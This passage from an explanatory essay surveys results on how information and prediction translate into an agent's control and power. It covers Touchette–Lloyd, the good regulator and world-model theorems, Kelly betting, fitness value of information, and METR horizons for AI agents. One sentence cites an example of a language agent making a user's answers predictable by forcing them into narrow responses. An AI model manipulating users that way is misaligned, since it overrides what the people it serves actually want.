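The last observed bit alone adds half a million bits of control. Wentworth took the example to suggest that, at best, each observed bit roughly doubles an agent's control. This can't be the exact rule, because the agent in the lamp example goes from 0 bits of control to 1, and doubling zero gives zero. He left the true upper limit open.

The password example is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem because Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how predictable the outcome becomes, while Wentworth measures it by how many different outcomes the agent can choose between. A sender without the password gets a string of zeros almost every time, so the output is already about as predictable as it could be, and knowing the password can hardly lower its entropy. But knowing the password lets the sender decide which message comes out.

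We could change the example so that a wrong password leaves a million random bits in place. An agent with the password can then remove a million bits of entropy by overwriting them, using only 50 bits of information. But the blind maximum is also a million bits, because it includes starting distributions in which the password is certain to be the one the blind agent happens to type. The theorem's limit for the sighted agent is therefore 1,000,050 bits. On Wentworth's measure, which is closer to instrumental power, a little more information can make an enormous difference.

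Such a difference is possible only if the world contains something like a lock. A thief who learns a bank customer's password can move a fortune with a few dozen bits, but only because the customer has filled the account and the bank has built a system that lets whoever enters the password move the money. The thief also has to know what the password is for. One reply to Wentworth models locks in a toy world made of a string of bits and reversible logic gates, in an attempt to count everything an agent must know. With one type of gate, listing all the lock's parts takes four addresses for each bit the lock controls, so an agent that had to know the whole list would always know more bits than it controlled.

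Even according to the reply, this is not a firm limit, because regular mechanisms have short descriptions. The rule "if the password is right, copy the whole block" is equally short whether the block has ten bits or ten million, and the thief never needs to see the bank's software. So a few bits of information can give an agent a great deal of control, but mostly where other people or nature have already concentrated that control behind something the agent can know, such as a password. The same skill at finding things out should therefore give an agent more control in a city full of accounts and institutions than on a desert island.

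### Does control require a model of the world?

These results concern how much control a given amount of information allows. An agent might also need a predictive model of its surroundings to control them well, which would make prediction necessary for power as well as helpful. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991, claiming that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from constantly reacting to it, without any internal representation.

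The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a partial answer, because an observer can use it to infer that an agent has information. *Proof Explained* does this with a milder guessing game, in which the computer's string becomes 00000 after a right guess and stays the same after a wrong one. No blind policy can remove more than 1 bit of entropy in this game. Suppose an agent lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. It has removed 2.17 bits, so its guesses must carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. This agent actually sees the first four bits of the string and assumes that the last is a 1. If the computer only picks strings ending in 1, the same agent removes all 4 bits of entropy, and we can infer that it has at least 3 bits of information. Success therefore implies that an agent has some information, but the amount we can infer is often less than it really has. The inferred information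 is also only about the present state, whereas an agent that plans ahead needs to know what its actions would lead to.

In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby describe a regulator that observes a system's state and chooses an action. The outcome depends on both the state and the action. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and is no more complicated than it needs to be. Conant and Ashby prove that such a regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. If it sometimes chose different actions in the same state, and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one that leads to the more common outcome. If the outcomes were the same, using more than one action would make the regulator needlessly complicated.

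The theorem's weakness is that Conant and Ashby count any function from the system's states to the regulator's actions as a "model". The regulator sees the state directly, so it has nothing to predict, and the function can assign the same action to every state. In the room with a master switch, the simplest good regulator presses that switch every time. By their definition, this regulator is a model of the lamp, even though it behaves the same whether the lamp is on or off.

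Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reached a much stronger conclusion in 2024 by requiring the agent to choose well both in its original environment and after a wide range of interventions on the environment's variables. They model the environment as a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. They prove that anyone who knew what the agent would do after each intervention could work out this network, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if it is nearly optimal. For example, someone who carries an umbrella when the barometer is low can do well without knowing what causes what, but only until someone moves the needle by hand. The theorem covers decisions like this one, where the action does not affect the other variables that matter to the payoff. It does not apply to an agent that only has to do well in one unchanging environment.

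### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ stays the same over time. A goal is a series of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

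Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

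The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent will try an action 100 times and can aim either to succeed more than 30 times or to succeed at most 30 times. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. We can estimate the probability of success on a single try by varying the threshold and noting where the agent switches goals.

For a transition with probability 1/2 and an agent that does at least 90 percent as well as the best, the error in the probability recovered from the agent's behavior is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Even if the agent does only a tenth as well as the best, the probability can be recovered to within about 0.02 at the greater depth. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of the world for long tasks, even if it fails most of them. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered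 accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption of competence, and the error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The bound allows large errors for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can handle ordinary events well while having little idea how likely the unusual ones are.

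The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have success rates of 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent.

The theorem shows that the policy contains as much information as a predictive model, whatever the agent's design. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain this information, even though it would make no forecasts. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and proves that less general agents also contain enough information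 to compute a model of the environment.

### Agents with a single goal

Most agents don't face every possible series of sub-goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals that Richens and colleagues use unnatural and ask what an agent must know to pursue just one ordinary goal, collecting as much reward as possible. They consider a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions and an observer who starts out completely ignorant of the transition probabilities. If the observer learns which policy is optimal, he gains exactly

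$$I=n\log_2 m$$

bits about the world. The figure is the same for every reward function that does not give all states the same reward. It is also the same whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones, or averages them over all time.

The proof uses symmetry. An agent that picks one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states has $m^n$ possible policies. If we swap what two actions do in some state, the best policy changes accordingly, and a totally ignorant observer considers the swapped world just as likely as the original. Each policy is therefore the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is best rules out all but $1/m^n$ of those worlds, so it provides $n\log_2 m$ bits of information.

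An agent with one goal can choose the best action in each state without knowing how likely each outcome is. With ten states and two actions, it needs only 10 bits of information, one for each state, whereas a full description of the world consists of 180 separate probabilities. Richens and colleagues' agents need those probabilities because they must be able to pursue many different goals. This matters for instrumental power because an agent can succeed at one thing with very little predictive knowledge, while broad competence over long tasks requires as much information as an accurate predictive model contains.

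Harwood and colleagues prove their result only for optimal policies, so it gives no figure for agents that are good but not optimal. The result also depends on the observer's initial ignorance, because someone who already knew that one action usually works better would learn less from seeing the policy. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, so an agent that found it by luck would reveal just as much about the world without having learned anything.

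### Information needed to reach a goal

Touchette and Lloyd's measure, low entropy, is a poor stand-in for success. A ship stuck on the rocks has a perfectly predictable position, and a good poker player wants his moves to be hard to predict. An informal extension of their theorem, from August 2026, replaces low entropy with a goal, which can be any probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's loss is how far the actual distribution of outcomes diverges from the goal, averaged over the states the agent might face. When the goal is a single outcome, the loss in each state is $-\log_2$ of the agent's chance of achieving it there.

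Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man wants to go out with an umbrella on wet days and without one on dry days. Staying at home counts as failure. If he knows nothing about the weather, the best he can do on this measure is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. He then succeeds half the time in either weather, for a loss of 1 bit. If he succeeds every day, the extended theorem implies that his actions carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem implies no such minimum, because a man who knew nothing about the weather could make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home.

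For an agent that sometimes fails, the extended bound includes a correction that weakens it. The measure also assigns an infinite loss to a man who always takes his umbrella, because he has no chance of success on dry days, even though he succeeds half the time. Like the original bound, the extended one covers a single step and gives only the minimum information that success requires. It does not prove that the agent knows how its actions work. Its author reports that language models helped significantly with the proofs, so it needs more independent checking than the published theorems.

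### Where prediction and control come apart

An agent can predict well without having control, or the reverse, and none of these theorems equates the two. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft from May, Csaky (2026) constructs small worlds that show both cases. In one, the agent identifies a hidden state perfectly but has zero empowerment. In another, it has as much empowerment as we like but learns nothing about the hidden state. Csaky's example of the second case is a robot that fully controls a light switch but doesn't know whether a hidden latch is open.

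An agent can sometimes predict perfectly by destroying information it could have learned. Suppose it has to forecast what an eight-digit dial will show tomorrow. It can read the dial and remember the number, or it can turn every digit to zero and forecast zeros. Either way it gets a perfect Brier score. But if it zeroes the dial without reading it, it learns nothing about the old setting, which may have been the combination to a safe. Csaky points out that the two methods use different resources. Remembering the number takes about 27 bits of memory. Zeroing the dial doesn't require that memory, but the agent must be able to turn every digit to zero from any starting position.

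A good forecasting record can be a sign of power that the agent already has. A manager who always meets her sales forecast may understand the market, or she may have told her staff to hold back orders once they reach the target. Csaky gives the example of a language agent that makes a user's later answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of responses, instead of working out what the user wants. A test of whether good forecasts lead to power would have to rule out such cases first.

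Csaky also proves that learning and influence can compete. If an agent and its surroundings interact only through a connection that can carry at most $b$ bits, the information flowing in and the influence flowing out add up to at most $b$ bits. Similarly, someone who talks for a whole phone call learns nothing from the person at the other end. These constructions prove that such trade-offs are possible, but they don't establish how often real agents face them.

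Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, find a conflict between prediction and physical efficiency. In the physics of information, an ideal device can extract a little energy by turning a bit with a known value into a random one, and it must spend at least as much to turn a random bit into a known one. Fiderer and colleagues apply this to an agent that sends an action $A_t$ into its environment in each round $t$ and receives a percept $S_t$ in return. If $M_t$ is the agent's memory, the most energy it can expect to gain per round, averaged over a long run, is

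$$W=\left\langle H(A_t\mid M_t)-H(S_t\mid M_t)\right\rangle$$

in units of the energy that one bit can yield. An agent gains more if it can predict its percepts, which lowers the second term, and if its own actions look random to it, which raises the first.

The two aims are compatible when the agent's actions don't affect what it perceives. For a broad class of such environments, Fiderer and colleagues prove that the most efficient agents are exactly those that predict as well as possible, act at random, and forget what they did. But when the agent's actions do affect what it perceives, it may have to remember them to predict its percepts, and then they no longer look random to it.

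In the simplest example from Fiderer and colleagues, an agent has two actions. One always produces the percept 0, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that uses both actions and predicts as well as possible has to remember which one it has just taken, and so can't gain net energy. If it chooses the actions equally often and forgets them, it gains 0.19 bits per round. The best agent takes the first action about 71 percent of the time, also forgets, and gains 0.27 bits. Better prediction would reduce this agent's gain, even with no fee for information and no rival watching. The amounts are tiny, since one bit yields about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. The paper leaves agents with goals of their own for future work.

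## How do slightly better decisions add up over time?

A farmer whose forecasts are right eight times in ten expects a harvest of 8.8 units, compared with 8 from the hardy crop. If she sells every harvest and spends the money, she gains an average of 8 units over ten years, equal to one extra harvest of the hardy crop. If she replants everything she grows, her gains and losses compound. Each right forecast raises her harvest by 25 percent relative to that of a neighbour who replants only the hardy crop, and each wrong one halves it. After 16 right forecasts in 20 years, she has $1.25^{16}\times0.5^4$, or about 2.2, times as much as the neighbour.

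The same forecasts can help an agent a lot or a little, depending on how its decisions combine. Gains can add up, or they can multiply, as with the replanted crop. In some tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, one failure ruins everything that came before it, so the agent has to get every step right.

### Gains that compound

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, analysed a gambler who reinvests his winnings. The gambler bets on baseball games between equally matched teams, and a private wire tells him each result while he can still bet at even odds. The wire is noisy, so its message is right only with probability $q$. If he stakes a fraction $\ell$ of his capital $V$ each time, then after $W$ wins and $L$ losses he has

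$$V_N=(1+\ell)^W(1-\ell)^L\,V_0$$

The growth rate $G$ is the average change per round in the base-two logarithm of his capital, so $G=1$ means that his money doubles every round. In the long run he wins a share $q$ of the rounds, which gives

$$G=q\log_2(1+\ell)+(1-q)\log_2(1-\ell)$$

This is highest when $\ell=2q-1$, and at that stake

$$G_{\max}=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Before the gambler receives the message, he has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. $G_{\max}$ is that bit minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is the mutual information between the message and the result. Each bit he learns about the result lets him double his capital at most once. Staking everything each time would give him a higher average capital, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and one wrong message would bankrupt him.

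| Chance of being right | Best stake (share of capital) | Growth rate (bits per round) | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.00029 | about 3,470 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | about 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | about 34 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | about 2 |

An edge of five percentage points makes money grow 25 times as fast as an edge of one. If $q=\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is small, then

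$$G_{\max}\approx\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\ln 2}\approx 2.9\,\varepsilon^2$$

The growth rate depends on the square of the edge because a gambler with a larger edge earns more on each dollar he stakes and can safely stake more dollars.

These are long-run rates, and luck can outweigh a small edge for a long time. After 3,470 rounds, the gambler who is right 51 percent of the time has typically doubled his money, but he still has about a 28 percent chance of having less than he started with.

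Kelly extends the result to events with any number of outcomes. Odds are fair when an outcome with probability $p(s)$ returns $1/p(s)$ dollars for each dollar staked. At fair odds the best growth rate is again the mutual information, and the gambler reaches it by dividing his capital among the outcomes in proportion to his probabilities after hearing the wire. If the odds instead imply some other probabilities $r(s)$, a gambler who knows the true ones can make his capital grow without any wire, at the rate

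$$G=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{r(s)}$$

What matters in such a market is how much more accurate his forecasts are than the ones behind the odds.

The bookmaker's cut can wipe out a small edge. If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, the gambler has to be right more than 51.3 percent of the time to gain anything, so at 51 percent he should not bet. Like the farmer with the weak forecast, he has real information, but it isn't good enough to change what he does. Kelly's theory also requires that the gambler can reinvest his profits and choose the size of his bets, and its derivation assumes that the rounds are independent.

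### Plants that hedge their bets

Populations also grow by multiplication, so Kelly's mathematics applies to natural selection. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) models annual organisms, such as desert plants, that must commit to a way of growing before the year's conditions are clear. It defines the fitness value of information as how much a lineage's long-term growth rate increases when it can respond to a cue.

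Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One type of seed leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year. Another type leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet year. A lineage that produced only one type would die out the first time it met the wrong weather. The best strategy is to produce the types in proportion to the probabilities of the years, just as the gambler divides his capital. Half the seeds then die each year, and the lineage multiplies by a geometric average of about 2.47 a year. With a perfect cue, which carries 1 bit, every seed would be the right type and the lineage would multiply by an average of about 4.95 a year, exactly twice as much.

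The cue is worth less if the wrong type for the year can still leave offspring. In another example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the first type leaves 5 offspring in its good year and 1 in its bad year, and the second leaves 3 and 1. Without a cue, the best mixture again multiplies by 2.47 a year. With a perfect cue, the lineage multiplies by only 3.87, so the bit of information adds 0.65 doublings a year. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the fitness value of a cue never exceeds its mutual information with the environment, and that the two are equal when the lineage can match its effective bets to the probabilities both with and without the cue.

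This limit assumes that the whole population gets the same cue, just as all of an investor's money follows the same tip. Rivoire and Leibler (2010) show in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* that a population can exceed the limit when each individual makes its own errors. Suppose a cue is right nine times in ten and the wrong type always dies. If all the seeds get the same cue, it adds 0.53 doublings a year. If each seed senses the weather separately with the same accuracy, nine in ten choose correctly every year, compared with half without a cue, which adds $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 doublings a year.

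Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, prove that individually sensed signals always add more to growth, on average, than their mutual information. They attribute the extra growth to selection, because individuals that happen to sense correctly leave more descendants. A single investor who relies on one forecast cannot benefit this way.

### Contests in which gains add up

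Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. At even odds and 51 percent accuracy, he gains an average of two cents a week, however long he plays. Even without compounding, small gains like these can decide a contest.

Suppose two players start with 50 units each and bet one unit per round until one of them has everything. Mathematicians call this game gambler's ruin. The better forecaster wins each round with probability 0.51. In any sequence of rounds that wins her the contest, she has won exactly 50 more rounds than she has lost. If we reverse every result in that sequence, her opponent wins instead. The original sequence is more likely than the reversed one by a factor of

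$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{50}\approx 7.4$$

The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, so her odds of winning the contest are 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If each side has 100 units, the exponent is 100, so her odds are about 55 to 1 and she wins 98 percent of the time.

She needs stakes that are small compared with both players' resources. If each player starts with only 10 units, she wins 60 percent of the time, and if they bet everything on the first round, she wins 51 percent. Smaller stakes also make the contest longer. It lasts an average of about 1,900 rounds with 50 units a side and about 4,800 with 100.

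An opponent who starts out much richer may still beat her. If she has 10 units and he has 50, she wins about 36 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without her edge.

### Why an edge needs many rounds

If the players instead stop after a fixed number of rounds $N$, the better player leads by $0.02N$ units on average, and the standard deviation of her lead is about $\sqrt N$. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the average lead because good and bad luck partly cancel out. After 100 rounds, she leads by an average of 2 units with a standard deviation of 10, so an observer could hardly tell that she is the better player. After 2,500 rounds, the average lead and the standard deviation are both 50, and she is ahead about 84 percent of the time. After 10,000 rounds, she leads by an average of 200 units with a standard deviation of 100.

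For any small edge $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds at which the average lead equals one standard deviation is about

$$N=\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

A player who is right 55 percent of the time needs about 100 rounds. As with Kelly's gambler, making the edge five times as large cuts the number of rounds needed by a factor of about 25.

Richard Grinold, a researcher in investment management, stated a similar rule for fund managers in 1989. His "fundamental law of active management" is

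$$\text{IR}=\text{IC}\times\sqrt{N}$$

A manager's information ratio, IR, is the expected return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. It can be calculated as $IR = IC\sqrt{N}$, where the information coefficient, IC, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes, and $N$ is the number of independent bets per year. A manager with a correlation of 0.1 needs 100 independent bets a year to reach a ratio of 1, and one with a correlation of 0.05 needs 400. A manager who correctly predicts 51 percent of outcomes that have an even chance has a correlation of 0.02 and needs 2,500.

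Small advantages add up much less when the bets are not independent. A manager who buys shares in 400 companies because she expects interest rates to fall has made something closer to one bet than to 400. Suppose the results of any two of her bets have a correlation of just 0.01. However many bets she makes, her average result will vary at least as much as the average of 100 independent bets. If she is right 51 percent of the time, her expected gain never exceeds a fifth of a standard deviation. If the errors her bets share follow a bell curve, she has only about a 58 percent chance of being ahead, even after a million bets.

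### Chains in which every step must succeed

A navigator who makes one wrong turn early in a journey may not be able to recover later. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. The agent therefore has an even chance of completing a task with $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps.

| Reliability of each step | Chain length with an even chance | Chance of completing 100 steps |
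|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | about 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 99% |

The length of chain an agent can complete depends on how often it fails at each step. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability eliminates nine failures in ten, so the agent has an even chance of completing a chain ten times as long. The same improvement would raise the growth rate of Kelly's gambler by less than 8 percent, because he was already doing almost as well as possible. Going from 51 to 55 percent makes the gambler's capital grow 25 times as fast, but it barely helps with a chain, because an agent that is right 55 percent of the time still has an even chance of completing only about one step.

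Correlated errors ruin the fund manager's diversification, but they can help an agent complete a chain of steps that must all succeed. An agent that fails independently at 1 percent of steps completes a 100-step chain 37 percent of the time. If the same number of failures all fall in one attempt out of every hundred, it completes the chain 99 percent of the time.

### Language models on long tasks

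Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in the length of task that a language model can complete. To isolate the effect of length, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

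In the first experiment, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have had about a 50 percent chance of keeping it right for 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step.

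To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models they tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still close to perfect at turn 100. The models did worse as the share of errors rose, and this was true of larger models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. But "thinking" versions of the Qwen3 models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

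In another experiment, the researchers measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step had a constant and independent chance of failure, GPT-5's result would imply a reliability of about 99.99 percent per step and Claude's about 99.95 percent. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish these two models, although GPT-5 completes tasks five times as long.

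Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, which may offer several ways to reach the goal. They also acknowledge that their measure gives no credit to a model that later corrects a mistake.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on software and reasoning tasks and records how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a very simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

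$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work would succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. Its horizon for 80 percent success should be 0.32 times $T_{50}$, and its horizon for 99 percent success about 1/69 of $T_{50}$. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

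The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, they would succeed at 12-hour tasks only about 0.4 percent of the time, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also points out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant risk, because most of the successes on long tasks would come from the most able people.

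Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if $\kappa=1$, falls during a task if $\kappa<1$, and rises if $\kappa>1$. He estimated $\kappa$ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he concludes that agents become less likely to fail as they progress.

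The choice of curve matters most when work must be highly reliable. If $\kappa$ is 0.6, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours has a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. If the risk were constant, its 99 percent horizon would be almost nine minutes. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long.

But a falling curve does not show that the risk falls during a task. The curve also flattens if some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, for the same reason it does with people of different abilities. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's and Hamilton's are always compatible with a risk that rises within each task.

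Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, though it may differ between tasks. Two attempts at a one-hour task then carry as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed at both attempts as often as it completes two-hour tasks. It should succeed at both less often than that if the risk falls during a task, because it goes through the risky opening twice, and more often if the risk rises.

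Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed to a rising risk for each of the five most capable models. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed by having people do them.

Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation behind these results, and that he checked the proofs himself. The results also depend on several assumptions he could not check, including that attempts at the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR's data don't include the same task at several lengths, so the results might only mean that difficulty for AI agents grows faster than the time people need. The data therefore leave open whether agents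 become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. Sinha and colleagues could observe every step in their experiments, and found that the error rate rose in some models, but that thinking before each answer could prevent this.

### Second chances and shrinking opportunities

An agent can complete much longer chains of steps if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it fails at 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those failures. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the chain length it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes, without repairing any, would help it exactly as much. This is one reason a better forecaster does not always finish more long projects than someone who forecasts worse but notices sooner when things go wrong.

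Kelly's gambler can always recover in principle because he never stakes everything, but if he loses half his capital, he has to double what remains to get back to where he started. In the gambler's ruin game, a player can recover from lost rounds only while she has money left. A player with a 51 percent chance of winning each round would eventually get ahead of her opponent and stay ahead if she could borrow without limit.

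Opportunities can also run out. A gambler who was right 55 percent of the time and compounded his winnings for 10,000 rounds would multiply his capital by more than $10^{21}$. Nobody could take the other side of bets that large. Kelly observes that when the odds on an outcome are too generous, people bet more on it and the odds fall. Once the gambler reaches the largest bet that anyone will accept, he gains the same average amount each round instead of compounding his winnings. With a limit of \$1,000 a round and 51 percent accuracy, he earns an average of \$20 a round, whether he owns a hundred thousand dollars or a hundred million.

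Plants eventually fill their habitat, but *The fitness value of information* treats growth as unlimited. Even without crowding, additional information may bring smaller gains. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* analyses a population in which the overall shares of environments and of individual types are fixed. In that population, the first small amount of information raises the growth rate most, and each further amount adds less.

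In contests with many rounds and tasks with many steps, further improvements add less as the chance of success approaches 100 percent. If each player starts with 50 units, raising one player's chance of winning a round from 51 to 52 percent raises her chance of winning the contest from 88 to 98 percent, but another percentage point adds less than 2. Similarly, raising an agent's reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from 61 to 95 percent. The next tenfold reduction in failures adds only about 4 percentage points, so it helps little unless it lets the agent take on longer tasks that are worth doing.

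## Does chaos cap what a better predictor can do?

A gambler who is right 55 percent of the time can keep that edge for thousands of rounds, because the last game is no harder to forecast than the first. But forecasts of a single system usually get worse the further ahead they reach. A meteorologist who is nearly always right about tomorrow may do no better than an almanac at forecasting a day next month. If even the most intelligent forecaster has the same limit, better prediction may give an agent much less power than its short-range accuracy suggests.

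### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical states soon lead to very different ones. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. It can happen even when the system follows simple rules with no randomness.

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error $\delta_0$, and errors grow at a rate $\lambda$. After a time $t$ her forecast is off by

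$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

She can use the forecast until the error reaches the largest size she can tolerate, $\Delta$. That happens at

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, $T$ is the prediction horizon. Beyond it, her forecasts would be no more accurate than long-run averages.

A better forecaster has a smaller $\delta_0$, but the horizon depends only on its logarithm, so each tenfold cut in the error adds the same amount of time. If a forecaster can see 10 days ahead and a tenfold improvement adds 5 days, she needs a hundredfold improvement to see 20 days ahead and a thousandfold one to see 25. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns. Thinking harder doesn't change $\lambda$, which is a property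 of the system.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, applies this reasoning to an idealised pinball machine. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are $L=5$ cm wide. The ball rolls without friction, bounces perfectly, and never changes speed. The player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

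Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $db$ apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions, $d\theta$, is at least $db/R$. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths now differ by an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

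$$2L\,d\theta\ \ge\ \frac{2L}{R}\,db=5\,db$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an error of $10^{-10}$ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, has become at least 2.4 cm. One ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
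|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 1 nanometre | about 10 |
| The diameter of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | about 12 |
| $6\times10^{-18}$ metres | about 22 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains the player only about four bounces, because $\ln 1000/\ln 5\approx4.3$.

AI Impacts treats 12 bounces as a limit for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle supposedly rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This overstates the quantum limit. The principle restricts the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and a heavy ball has a lot of momentum. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow an error of about $6\times10^{-18}$ metres, as in the last row of the table. In practice, heat and the atomic roughness of the disks would limit prediction much sooner.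 But the mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because even placing the ball more than ten million times as precisely adds only ten bounces, which take half a second at that speed.

### The weather horizon

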